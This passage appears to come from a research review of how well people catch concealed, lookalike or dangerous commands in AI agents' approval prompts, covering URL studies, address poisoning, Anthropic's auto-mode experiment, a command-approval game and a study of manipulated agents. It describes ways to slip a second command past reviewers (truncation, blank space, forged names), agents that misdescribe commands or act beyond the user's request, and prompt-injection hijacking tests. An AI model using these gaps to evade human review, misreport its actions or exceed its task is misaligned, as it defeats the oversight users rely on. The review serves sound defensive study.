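A browser's filter doesn't guarantee that the lookalikes it lets through are easy to spot. Its rules also apply only to the browser's own address bar. If an agent proposes a command that contains a web address, the approval prompt shows that address before any browser has processed it, so the reader is protected only if the prompt's developer has built a similar filter.

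### What a correct reference changes

When a correct copy appears next to the string, the reader can compare the two character by character instead of relying on memory. She doesn't need to know what the name means or how it is normally spelled. This helps most with unfamiliar names, because she can't check their spelling from memory.

Seeing the genuine text next to a forgery doesn't help when the two look identical. Gabrilovich and Gontmakher put their forged microsoft.com next to the real one on a web page and asked visitors whether they could tell the difference, which is impossible by eye if the font draws the original and substituted letters the same way.

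Even when the difference is visible, the reader has to compare the two spellings to notice it. In the Bank of the West test, six participants clicked a security company's logo on the fake page, which opened a window with information about the real site, including the address bankofthewest.com. The correct and forged spellings were then both on the screen, but at least five of the six missed the double "v", since only one person in the whole experiment noticed it. They took the window as reassurance. An approval prompt could make the same mistake likely by showing a trusted name without telling the reader what to compare it with.

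The reference that a user compares a name against also has to come from somewhere other than the suspect text. If an agent has picked up a forged name from a web page, it may repeat that name in its description of the command, and the description will then match the command. The user's original instruction is a better reference, provided that she typed the name herself.

Long random strings are harder to compare than words. Security software sometimes asks two people to compare key fingerprints, which are codes that show whether they both hold the same encryption key, and commands can contain similar identifiers. Comparing one with a trusted copy takes patience, and people are likely to check the beginning and end and skip the middle. Someone who reads only the first four and last four characters of a 40-character identifier has checked a fifth of it, so she has an 80% chance of missing a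 single different character at a random position, however good her eyesight is.

Explaining the string is another way to help. In *I Don't Need an Expert! Making URL Phishing Features Human Comprehensible*, Althobaiti, Meng and Vaniea (2021) had 153 people judge the safety of links with different amounts of assistance. Their judgments were 65% accurate with only the domain name highlighted, 83% with a short summary of facts about the link, and 93% with a full report. A report can state what is wrong, whereas people shown only a highlighted domain have to recognise it themselves. These figures combine dangerous and safe links of several kinds, so they don't give a detection rate for lookalikes, and the participants were all concentrating on the links.

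### Noticing a change without being asked

The experiments by Thao and by Dhamija both asked people to think about safety. Dhamija and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore couldn't test lack of attention, and they expected people outside the laboratory to do worse than their participants. Forgeries were also unusually common, making up 12 of the 19 scored websites and 11 of the 18 domain names, while somebody who approves an agent's commands may go months without encountering one. People tend to miss rare things more often.

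*URL Inspection Tasks* (Lain, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2025) says that recent studies identify inattentiveness, rather than lack of education, as one of the key factors in successful phishing. This agrees with Dhamija's older finding that scores had no significant relationship with education, age or hours spent at a computer, although 22 people are too few to rule such relationships out. The 2025 claim is about phishing in general, so it doesn't replace the older figures for lookalikes, but it suggests that they are too optimistic for people who are busy with something else.

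Lain and colleagues respond by interrupting people with small challenges, loosely inspired by the puzzles websites use to block bots. To solve one, the user has to interact with the link's address and understand its basic structure. This in effect replaces the hardest task with the easier one of judging a single string. Something similar could work in an approval prompt, such as asking the user to identify the website a command will contact. It would slow down every harmless request, and it would not help with a name whose letters look identical to the real ones.

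For visible changes, the estimates of 65% and 77% from Thao's data are likely to be high, because participants saw well-known names in isolation and were answering a question about safety. Developers in the middle of other work will probably notice fewer changes, but how many fewer is unclear because none of the participants was doing another task at the time.

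## Judging how well people notice text that is cut off or pushed aside

When an approval prompt wraps, spaces out or shortens a command, part of the command can end up a scroll or a click away, and users have to decide whether to look at it. If they don't, they can't catch a forged name or an extra command there, however carefully they read the rest. The nearest evidence on how people handle this comes from research on long web addresses and from payments to cryptocurrency addresses that software shortens.

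### Why a part can pass for the whole

An English sentence ends with a full stop, but a shell command needs no closing mark. `ls` is a complete command and so is `ls; date`, so a reader who sees only `ls` has no grammatical reason to think that anything is missing. It matters a great deal where the cut falls. Take this harmless line, which prints three words and then the date and time:

```
echo one two three; date
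```

The cut is easier to notice if the display stops after `thr`, which leaves a broken word, than if it stops after `three`, which leaves a valid command that does something sensible.

Blank space can also keep people from noticing text, even when all of it is inside the window. People are used to text ending where blank space begins, so a reader who sees that the rest of a line looks empty will probably move on to the buttons and could miss a second command further along the line or several lines down.

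Wrapping can also obscure where a command begins. A terminal 80 characters wide spreads a 200-character command over three lines. Unless the prompt marks the wrap, the reader can't tell whether a new line on the screen starts a new command or continues the old one. If a second command begins halfway along the second line, the only thing separating it from the first may be a semicolon.

Users also have good reasons not to open a shortened command. Opening it takes time, and the user can't know beforehand whether the hidden part matters. If the visible part fits the agent's description, she will expect the rest to fit too. She will nearly always be right, which gives her less reason to look next time. An ellipsis doesn't help her decide, because it looks the same whether it replaces five characters or five hundred.

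If the software records each time a user scrolls or expands a prompt, an evaluator can measure how many users brought the hidden text onto the screen. Users can't read text they never displayed, so the share who noticed what it said can't be larger than the share who opened it. If 20% of users expand a shortened command and 30% refuse it, at least a third of the refusals came from users who never saw the hidden part. These records don't show whether users noticed text that was already on the screen but pushed aside by blank space. To find that out, evaluators have to track users' eyes or ask them afterwards what they saw.

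### Stopping at the familiar name

People can mistake part of a string for the whole even when the string is short and fully visible. In a web address, the name just before the ending (such as .com) identifies the site, and anything before that name is a subdomain that the site's owner can choose freely. So profile.facebook.com belongs to Facebook, but facebook.profile.com belongs to whoever owns profile.com.

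In *What is this URL's Destination?*, Albakry, Vaniea and Wolters (2020) tested whether people know the difference by asking 1,929 participants multiple-choice questions about where a series of web addresses would lead. Twelve of the addresses had the form above. Participants correctly answered an average of 5.2 out of six when the organisation's name was in the position that determines where the address leads, but 1.2 out of six when the name was only a subdomain.

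Participants averaged 6.4 correct answers out of 12. Someone who always picked the organisation they recognised, without looking at its position, would have scored 6. About a third of the participants (623 people) did this on all 12 addresses, and only 161 (8.3%) answered all of them correctly.

With its "https://" prefix, facebook.profile.com is 28 characters long, and none of it was hidden. Many participants seem to have recognized a name and based their answers on it. However, the experiment can't distinguish people who stopped reading from people who read every letter but didn't know the rule. Similarly, a user who approves `ls; date` may have stopped reading at `ls`, or may have read the whole line without knowing what a semicolon does.

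Technical experience helped only a little. Albakry and colleagues grouped participants by how they said they used technology. The most technical group, 38% of whom had experience of coding or web development, answered correctly for 25% of the misleading addresses, compared with 16% for the group with the least such experience. Professional developers might do better than either group, since most of the technical group had never written code.

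This experiment is closer to everyday use than the lookalike studies in one respect. Its advertisement and instructions didn't mention security, so participants had less reason to be suspicious. But each address also came with a question about how safe it would be to click on, so they were still prompted to think about safety.

### What happens when the string gets longer

Reynolds, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators*, used longer and more varied addresses. They had 94 people write down which website each address pointed to, and accepted either the right name or a warning that the address was malicious. Participants were right about 93% of the genuine addresses but only 40% of the altered ones. Their success depended heavily on the type of alteration:

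| Type of address | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Genuine | 93.0% |
| Misspelled name | 69.8% |
| Lookalike characters from another alphabet | 52.7% |
| Familiar name used as a subdomain | 31.1% |
| Real site name at the end of a long chain of subdomains | 25.8% |

The table gives only weak evidence that length itself makes an address harder to judge. Long chains of subdomains were the hardest of the 13 alterations, but the last two rows both rely on a name in a misleading position, and people did only about five percentage points worse on the long version. The 1,105 altered addresses were divided among 13 types, so each percentage rests on roughly 85 answers, and a gap of that size could easily be chance. Most of the difficulty seems to come from people looking in the wrong place.

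In a second exercise, participants highlighted the parts of an address that told them which site it was. In the long deceptive addresses, they marked the beginning more often than the end, except for a phrase in capital letters near the end that made the address look like a bank's secure site. Reynolds and colleagues suggest that people either expect names to come first or get tired of reading. The capitalized phrase is some evidence against tiredness as the full explanation, since people evidently reached the end when something there stood out.

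The exercise also tested a simpler display, with some of the confusing text removed or decoded, as a browser would do. Seven of the 30 people who saw this version highlighted the correct part of the deceptive address, compared with none of the 55 others who saw the address in full. A browser can remove that text because it has no effect on which site opens. Shortening a command in an approval prompt is riskier, because the shell will run the whole command and the omitted text could be the part the user needs to judge.

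An eye-tracking study points in the same direction. Ramkumar et al. (2020) asked people to classify web addresses as safe or unsafe and found that they spent more time on longer ones, but only up to a point. Beyond that point, longer addresses get less time per character. The large literature on how people read prose may not apply here, because Fitzsimmons, Jayes and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of skim reading and navigation when reading hyperlinks*, found that people process words on the web very differently from how they do in typical reading experiments. Reading a command to dismiss a prompt may well differ from both.

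Like the people in the lookalike studies, the participants in the experiments by Albakry and by Reynolds had no other task, so the results are probably too favourable. They also saw the complete address, so the experiments didn't test scrolling or truncation. Reynolds and colleagues didn't vary screen size, although 86 of their 94 participants browsed mainly on phones.

### Shortened addresses and address poisoning

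Cryptocurrency wallets, the programs people use to send digital money, truncate the account addresses they show. On Ethereum and Binance Smart Chain, two public ledgers of transactions, an address is a string of 40 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f). Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues checked three popular wallets in January 2025 for *Blockchain Address Poisoning* (2025). MetaMask and Phantom displayed only the first four and last four characters, and Trust Wallet displayed the first two and last four.

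Cryptocurrency addresses are hard to memorise, so people often copy them from their list of past transactions. In address poisoning, a thief adds an entry to that list with an address that begins and ends like one the victim has paid before, hoping the victim will copy it by mistake. Cryptocurrency payments can't be reversed.

Tsuchiya and colleagues searched both ledgers for such attempts from July 2022 to June 2024:

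| | Ethereum | Binance Smart Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 17.4 million | 252.7 million |
| Addresses targeted | 1.3 million | 16.1 million |
| Payments to a lookalike address | 1,738 | 4,895 |
| Total lost | $79.3 million | $4.5 million |
| Median payment | $2,160 | $85 |

Altogether, 6,633 payments worth at least $83.8 million went to the wrong address. The true total is higher because the search covered only a few currencies tied to the dollar, so it missed a well-known case in which one person lost about $68 million in another currency. Victims weren't always careful even when sending large sums. One sent just under $2 million to a thief and then another $2 million within ten blocks, about two minutes on Ethereum.

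These counts look reliable. The researchers checked the 30 largest payments on each ledger by hand and found no errors. Over the months that both studies cover, their Ethereum total of $76.81 million almost matches the $76.79 million they report for an independent study, *Characterizing Ethereum Address Poisoning Attack* (2024). *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (2026) identified fake currencies differently and also found 92.6% of the attempts in the Ethereum data it compared.

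The figures are much harder to interpret as a measure of what people notice. Only about one attempt in 41,000 led to a payment, but many of the others had no chance of success, whether or not anyone noticed them. The most frequently imitated accounts were mainly cryptocurrency exchange accounts that ordinary users don't normally pay. One Coinbase account had 143,764 lookalikes, and the researchers found no successful attack involving accounts of this kind. Some wallets also hide suspicious entries, and some owners may never have paid the real recipient again.

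A detection rate would need a different denominator, the number of times someone was about to pay with both the real and the forged address in view. The ledgers don't record that, or what the 6,633 payers looked at. Some may have compared only the first and last characters, while others may have clicked on the latest entry without reading any of it. *There Will Be Spam* (2026) says that users often rely only on the beginning and end of an address. This is plausible, and the thieves clearly counted on it, but the paper states it as background, not as a finding.

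How closely a forged address resembles the real one offers a small clue to how many characters people compare. If they compared many, closer forgeries should succeed more often, but Tsuchiya and colleagues found no strong linear relationship between similarity and success across all the forged addresses. But when several forgeries targeted the same victim, as happened in 79% of the successful attacks on Ethereum, the one that received the money was disproportionately often the most similar or the earliest.

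This second comparison is better because it partly controls for differences between victims. It suggests that some victims saw more of the address than a wallet displays, perhaps on a transaction lookup website, since these tend to show more digits. But the larger criminal groups may have both produced closer forgeries and made more attempts, in which case similarity would correlate with success even if no victim compared addresses.

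In the same data, the researchers also identified 681 payments by 501 users, worth about $5.5 million, that apparently went to mistyped addresses rather than to thieves. In around 85% of the Ethereum cases, the address was one edit away from the right one. Some people had hit a neighbouring key, and others had typed a character that looks similar, such as "b" for "d". These users had the string in front of them and money at stake, and they either didn't check it or missed the error. Here too, the data don't record the typing errors that people caught in time.

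### From addresses to commands

When a wallet shows only eight characters of an address, two addresses that share those characters look identical on the screen. This is a failure of the display, so the address poisoning figures are strong evidence that truncation can be expensive, but weak evidence about how observant people are.

Truncation could be even harder to notice in a command than in a wallet address. Regular wallet users know that addresses are longer than what they see, and thousands of payments still went to the wrong address. A command has no standard length, so the user of an approval prompt may not realise that anything is missing. But if she does expand it, she will find mostly words, which are more informative than another 32 hexadecimal digits of an address would be.

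Where the text is cut also matters. The three wallets remove the middle of an address and keep both ends. Some of the transaction lookup websites cut mainly from one side or don't cut at all. Tsuchiya and colleagues think that showing more of one side might work because thieves concentrate on the first and last characters, but that advantage could disappear once thieves adapt. An approval prompt that always cuts the same part of a command has a similar weakness, because anyone who knows the rule knows which part the user won't see.

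The experiment by Albakry and colleagues is probably the most relevant to short commands that fit on the screen. `ls; date` is only eight characters long, so it isn't truncated, and noticing the second command depends on whether the user reads past the familiar `ls`. The results for web addresses suggest that many people wouldn't, but a developer who types semicolons every day has far more practice with commands than most participants had with subdomains.

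None of these figures can be used as the detection rate for an approval prompt. The 25.8% for long subdomains is the share of answers that correctly identified a website or called the address malicious, and nobody in that experiment had to refuse anything. There is even less evidence on spacing, because neither Albakry nor Reynolds varied the blank space inside a string, and the ledgers contain no data on it. A small experiment could begin to fill this gap by showing people the same two harmless commands, sometimes close together and sometimes far apart, and asking afterwards how many commands the prompt contained. That question would measure whether people saw the second command, separately from whether they would have refused it.

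## Setting a baseline with dangerous commands shown in plain view

The refusal rate for dangerous commands that the prompt shows in full is a useful baseline for measuring how many people notice a concealed second command. Commands shown in full are the easiest to see and recognise, so a user who approves one is unlikely to catch the same command hidden by blank space or a cut-off line in the same session. The baseline is therefore a rough ceiling on the refusal rate for concealed commands.

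There is also a floor, the false alarm rate, because a perfectly concealed command looks like any harmless request.

The ceiling isn't strict, because clumsy concealment can look odd, and a strange character might alarm somebody who would have approved the plain version. The ceiling also applies only to the setting in which it was measured, and two sources from 2026 give very different values. People refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands in an experiment by Anthropic and about two thirds in a browser game.

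### One dangerous prompt in a coding session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced on 7 August that automatic review would become the standard setting for most subscribers, and described the experiment that helped justify the change. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was of interest.

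Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approval did no damage. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused.

With that many people, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts.

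Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Those who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been clicking faster than the others from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or how the timing of the change was chosen, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

Anthropic also looked at ordinary use of Claude Code, where users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that many of them are clicking by reflex. The approval rate alone can't show this, because a user who read every prompt carefully would also approve 97% of them if 97% were fine. Anthropic makes a stronger argument by comparing prompts with plans, the outlines of intended work that Claude Code can present for approval. Users reject 39% of plans.

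So the same product can get people to push back. But a user may reject a plan simply because she wants the work done differently. The 39% is evidence that people engage with plans, but we can't infer much from it about whether they would notice danger in one.

Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance. For most of them, the rule covered any command or any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A detection rate measured on prompts doesn't apply to commands that these settings allow without a prompt.

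### How far to trust the 13.6%

The experiment supported a product decision that Anthropic announced in the same article, and Anthropic chose which details to publish. The article gives no examples of the dangerous commands. In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that people who have to approve every few steps will not do so safely, but asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

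The setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers had no stake in the code, and some may have recognised a dangerous command but approved it anyway because they thought nothing in a test environment could hurt them. The vendor recorded only the answer, so it couldn't distinguish these approvals from failures to notice the danger. But people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder. Developers working on their own machines have more to lose but are also in more of a hurry.

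The most serious gap is that Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the testers, so it isn't clear how many of the 143 had noticed the danger. The closest substitute is the 3% of prompts that ordinary users reject, but that figure comes from different people in a different setting, and some of those rejections were surely justified. If the testers refused harmless prompts at about that rate, their answers carried some information about danger early in a session (17% against 3%) but almost none after 50 prompts (5% against 3%).

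The result shouldn't be put down to careless testers, because *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found a similar split within individuals. Of the respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Most respondents (62%) were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands, but those more concerned about risk weren't consistently more careful about approvals. These findings, like those from the interviews and survey by Salerno and colleagues, are self-reported.

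### The comparison with automatic review

Anthropic gave the same dangerous commands to the classifier, the model that makes the decisions in automatic review. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused six that the classifier had allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
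|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The second row shows that the testers refused six of the 116 commands the classifier let through. They would have refused about 16 if their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's decisions, so the commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to catch as well. Adding these testers as a second check would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

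Anthropic doesn't report a false alarm rate for the classifier on these prompts either, so a fair comparison of the 89% and the 13.6% would need the false alarm rate for each.

Anthropic's other evidence comparing automatic review with human approval is weaker. From May to June 2026, it had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

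In a separate test, the company Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models through instructions planted in outside content, and none succeeded with automatic review switched on. But only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, so automatic review had very little to prevent. Its effect was clearer on OpenAI's Codex, where it cut the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. No people took part, so neither result shows how well a human reviewer would have done.

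### A game with a threat in every third command

The developer site scalex.dev published a browser game in which the player approves or refuses an AI agent's commands for 60 seconds. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses more than 40,000 plays and about 409,000 decisions. That is roughly ten decisions per play, or at most six seconds for each. About 34% of the commands were threats. The average player missed one threat in three, but how many depended on the kind of threat:

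| Kind of threat | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Obviously destructive, such as erasing the whole disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system's settings | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running untrusted code | 33.4% |
| Reading files outside the task, such as stored passwords | 35.0% |

Players were best at spotting commands that would wreck the machine, which are also the ones developers joke and warn each other about. Players were three times as likely to miss commands that quietly read a file of cloud credentials. The second command in a concealed pair would more likely be of this quiet kind.

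Players missed the threat in `npm run analyze` most often, with 64.7% approving it. This command runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". Usually that script is a harmless tool that measures a program's size, but in the game it also sent data to an outside server. The full script appeared in the agent's history log, just above the prompt.

The game contained three threats of this type, in which the dangerous text was on the screen, a line or two away from a familiar name. Players missed them 52.5% of the time overall, compared with 28.4% for the other threats that sent data out or ran untrusted code. Three commands are a small sample, and their individual miss rates ranged from 44.9% to 64.7%, but they are the closest thing in the game to a concealed second command. The answers don't show whether the players who missed them never looked up at the log or read it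 and saw nothing wrong.

In real use, the script may not be on the screen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and found that the user's review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched to approving actions automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the user's files. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but whether it is safe depends on what the file contains, which a prompt can leave out even when it displays the full command.

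Players also refused many harmless commands. They blocked 59% of requests to download packages from a company's internal server, 45% of requests to clear out a folder of build output, and 43% of requests to stop a program that was occupying a network port. scalex.dev picked these as examples of overblocking, so the overall false alarm rate was presumably lower, but it hasn't published that rate. About a third of players (35.2%) caught every threat, though a typical play had only three or four. Only 20.8% caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands, and 7% approved everything.

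Some of the game's "threats" were also debatable. Players split almost evenly over a request to display the shell's settings file, where some developers keep passwords and others keep nothing sensitive. Players who approved it may have been thinking of their own machines, so their approval doesn't necessarily mean they were inattentive.

### Why the two rates are so far apart

scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue*, the post that introduced the game, told players what to look for by asking how well they could tell dangerous commands from harmless ones under time pressure. Anthropic's testers thought they were taking part in a coding study. In terms of the three tasks used in research on lookalike characters, players judged single items they knew might be bad, while testers had to notice something during other work.

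Threats were also common in the game, at about one command in three, while a tester saw one dangerous prompt in an entire session. The game froze for a couple of seconds after an error, so players quickly learned of their mistakes. They had also chosen to play a game about security, and could play again and learn the commands. But time pressure presumably made the players miss more, so the gap might have been wider without it.

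Not all of this gap has to come from players being better at telling safe from dangerous. Psychologists separate two things that affect a detection rate. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell the two kinds of item apart. The criterion is how much evidence she needs before she says no. A standard measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1). Take a person with a d′ of 1. If she refuses at the slightest doubt, she might stop 66% of dangerous commands and 28% of harmless ones. If she refuses only when she is nearly certain, she might stop 13.6% of dangerous commands and 1.8% of harmless ones. Her ability to judge commands is the same in both cases.

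These false alarm rates are invented for the calculation, and nobody has published the real ones for either group. But the heavy overblocking in the game and the 3% rejection rate in ordinary use are at least consistent with much of the difference lying in the criterion. Research on rare targets also gives a good reason to expect this.

### The prevalence effect

People miss a target more often when it is rare. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) first demonstrated this for searches like looking for knives in luggage or tumours in X-ray images. Participants looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects. When 1% of images contained a target instead of 50%, participants missed 30% of targets instead of 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

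The effect also occurs in experts. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half of these images showed cancer, but they were added so gradually that only about 1% of all cases in the workload showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 images in one laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. Their false alarm rate was 20% in normal work and 27% in the laboratory, but that difference could be due to chance.

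Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the laboratory differed from the clinic in more than the share of cases with cancer. They argue that motivation can't easily explain the result, since the radiologists did worse when they believed the patients were real.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one (a standardised difference of 1.80), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets didn't reliably change. The shift tended to be larger in small studies, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true average is probably lower.

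The shift was also larger when participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the effect in settings without it. A user of an AI agent gets vague feedback, since usually nothing bad happens after she approves a command. It is an open question whether this works more like the laboratory's feedback or like no feedback.

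Most of these experiments used pictures. The closest evidence for text comes from *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), in which participants did a simulated clerical job with 300 emails containing personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell increasingly steeply as attacks became rarer. At 1%, each participant faced only about three attacks, so individual scores must have been imprecise.

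Sawyer and Hancock describe what they call a prevalence paradox. When software removes most attacks, the remaining ones become rarer, and people get worse at catching them. The same applies to an AI agent if the software silently blocks dangerous commands and sends the rest to the user. If the software instead approves clearly safe commands and asks only about doubtful ones, dangerous commands make up a larger share of the prompts, and users should get better at catching them.

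The rarity of each type of target also affects how often people spot it. In a baggage-screening game described in Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Someone who has learned to watch for commands that delete files may therefore catch those and still miss a concealed second command, which she has probably never seen before.

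Researchers have had little success making people better at finding rare targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, one series of experiments tested seven remedies, including slower responses and working in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also raised the false alarm rate. The scalex.dev game was in effect one long burst of this kind, so it isn't surprising that its players caught many threats but also blocked many harmless commands.

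### Habituation

Habituation is a separate problem. It comes from seeing the same kind of message repeatedly, so it would occur even if dangerous prompts were common. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at security warnings. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and continued to fall after that.

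*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) measured how attention to warnings changed over several days. Fifteen people in a scanner rated the severity of warnings once a day for five days, seeing each warning for three seconds. An eye tracker counted how often their gaze rested on a warning, and the average fell from 9.1 times on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. Users who look at a prompt less are less likely to reach a second command further along the line.

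Their second experiment measured what people did. For three weeks, 102 students with Android phones installed and ranked three apps each weekday from a store the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a message listed the permissions the app wanted. The researchers told the students never to install an app that asked for any of four permissions, such as deleting their photos, and the students had to pass a quiz on the list before starting. At the beginning, they refused 87% of the apps that broke the rule. By the end, they refused 64%, and those whose message had always looked the same refused only 55%.

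This decline can't be a prevalence effect, because the risky requests never became rare. They made up 37% of the messages (2,695 of 7,248). The students might have learned that nothing bad happened after they installed a forbidden app, which would be a different process from habituation. But those whose messages kept changing in appearance had the same experience and still refused 76% of the risky requests at the end, so habituation probably explains a good part of the drop. Vance and colleagues don't report how often the students turned down safe apps.

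Anthropic's experiment can't separate the two effects. A tester who had approved 50 harmless prompts had both got used to the prompt and learned that danger was rare, and either could explain the fall from 17% to 5%. The game is even less help. Its players missed more threats towards the end of the minute, and scalex.dev suggests they may have been tired or rushing to beat the clock.

An older experiment is perhaps the most relevant to concealed commands. Vance and colleagues summarise a study in which Bravo-Lillo and others showed people the same dialog box many times in quick succession and then changed its contents. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed to a third. People missed this visible change because they had stopped reading a message they thought they knew.

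The students in the app experiment saw fewer than five messages per weekday. Anthropic says that its prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. At that rate, habituation could set in within a morning, and a test with only ten prompts per participant would overestimate how much people notice in normal use.

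## Checking whether people notice when the agent misdescribes or exceeds its task

A user can also approve something she didn't intend when the whole command is on the screen and looks harmless. The agent may have described the action wrongly, or it may have described it correctly although she never requested it. Suppose that she asks which files are in a folder:

| Problem | Agent's description | Command | What she would have to notice |
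|---|---|---|---|
| None | List the files | `ls` | – |
| Concealed command | List the files | `ls; date`, with `; date` out of view | Text that she can't see |
| Wrong description | List the files | `date` | The description doesn't match the command |
| Unrequested action | List the files and print the date | `ls; date` | She didn't ask for the date |

A better display would expose the concealed command. It wouldn't correct a wrong description, because the user already sees the full command and has to know what `date` does to catch the error. Users can spot an accurately described but unrequested action without technical knowledge, by comparing it with their instruction, but they also have to decide whether they mind it. This makes unrequested actions hard to score, since a user who approves one may have overlooked it or may be glad to have it.

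A concealed command will usually come with a description that leaves it out. If the description accounts for everything the user can see, she has little reason to look for more. So trust in the agent's description matters for concealed commands too, although most research on such trust involves other kinds of tasks.

### Nine tasks with a manipulated agent

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested whether people notice when somebody has turned their AI agent against them. They recruited 303 people online and gave each three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, producing a medical report or comparing ways to travel. The instructions presented each task as ordinary work, with a role and a goal. The session took about 40 minutes.

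The agent did something wrong in every task. A cover letter contained an oddly spelled word, a fare comparison overstated one company's price, and a flight booking disclosed health information from an earlier task. The manipulations worked 98.9% of the time when the researchers tested them beforehand with the model used in the study.

Li and colleagues later asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. They counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing, and separately counted the people who could also describe what had gone wrong.

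Among people who had seen only a general notice at the start, 8.6% noticed something and 2.7% identified the problem. These percentages seem to be shares of tasks rather than people, because 85 of the 303 participants (28%) count as having noticed a problem, twice the overall rate of 14.1%.

Both figures are low, but the 8.6% is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues describe no task in which the agent worked properly, so there is no false alarm rate. If 8.6% of people would also have found something questionable in an honest cover letter, the result doesn't measure their ability to detect deception. This affects the 2.7% less, since someone who is merely suspicious is unlikely to guess the right problem.

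Inattention also can't explain every miss. The odd spelling was visible in the letter, but participants probably had to look up the fare elsewhere to discover that the comparison was wrong, so even a careful reader of the agent's answer might have missed that error.

### What the three warnings changed

Each participant received one of three warnings:

| Warning | How it appeared | Noticed something |
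|---|---|---|
| Passive notice | Once, at the start | 8.6% |
| Persistent reminder | An icon and a short warning with every response | 20.0% |
| Active alert | A dialog that interrupted the work after suspicious output and required acknowledgement | 25.0% |

Only 24% of the people who received the passive notice noticed it. The share who could describe the problem was 2.7% with the passive notice and 17.2% with the active alert.

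The persistent reminder appeared with every response, so it didn't show which ones were wrong. It may have improved people's judgement or made them suspicious of everything, and we can't tell which without honest tasks. The active alert singled out suspicious output, so some of those who said "yes" may just have been repeating the alert. Even with a warning designed to interrupt them, people still failed to report anything unusual about three quarters of the time.

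The alert made much more difference in some tasks than in others. For the cover letter, the share of people who noticed something rose from 6.3% with the passive notice to 40% with the alert, and for a web search it rose from 9.8% to 50%. The increase was smaller for the travel comparison (7.9% to 15%) and for a task involving email (9.3% to 15%). Li and colleagues conclude that an interruption works best when people can check the output easily. This is plausible, and it suggests that an alert on an approval prompt should point to the suspicious part of the command instead of asking the user to be careful.

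However, the paper gives two sets of group sizes. The method section describes random assignment to groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but the results tables list 183, 60 and 60. The second set fits the results better. With 60 people in the alert group, about 20 would have done each task, and 40%, 50% and 15% of 20 are whole numbers of people (eight, ten and three). If the second set is right, it is unclear how the groups became so uneven, and differences between the people in them could explain part of the apparent effect of the warnings. The five-point gap between the reminder and the alert could also easily be chance.

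Warnings can also reassure people. Among participants who noticed no problem, those who saw the reminder or the alert often reported a larger increase in trust. Some said the alerts made them feel safer. Approval prompts might have the same effect if users see regular prompts as a sign that the software is controlling the risk.

### Trust, confidence and expertise

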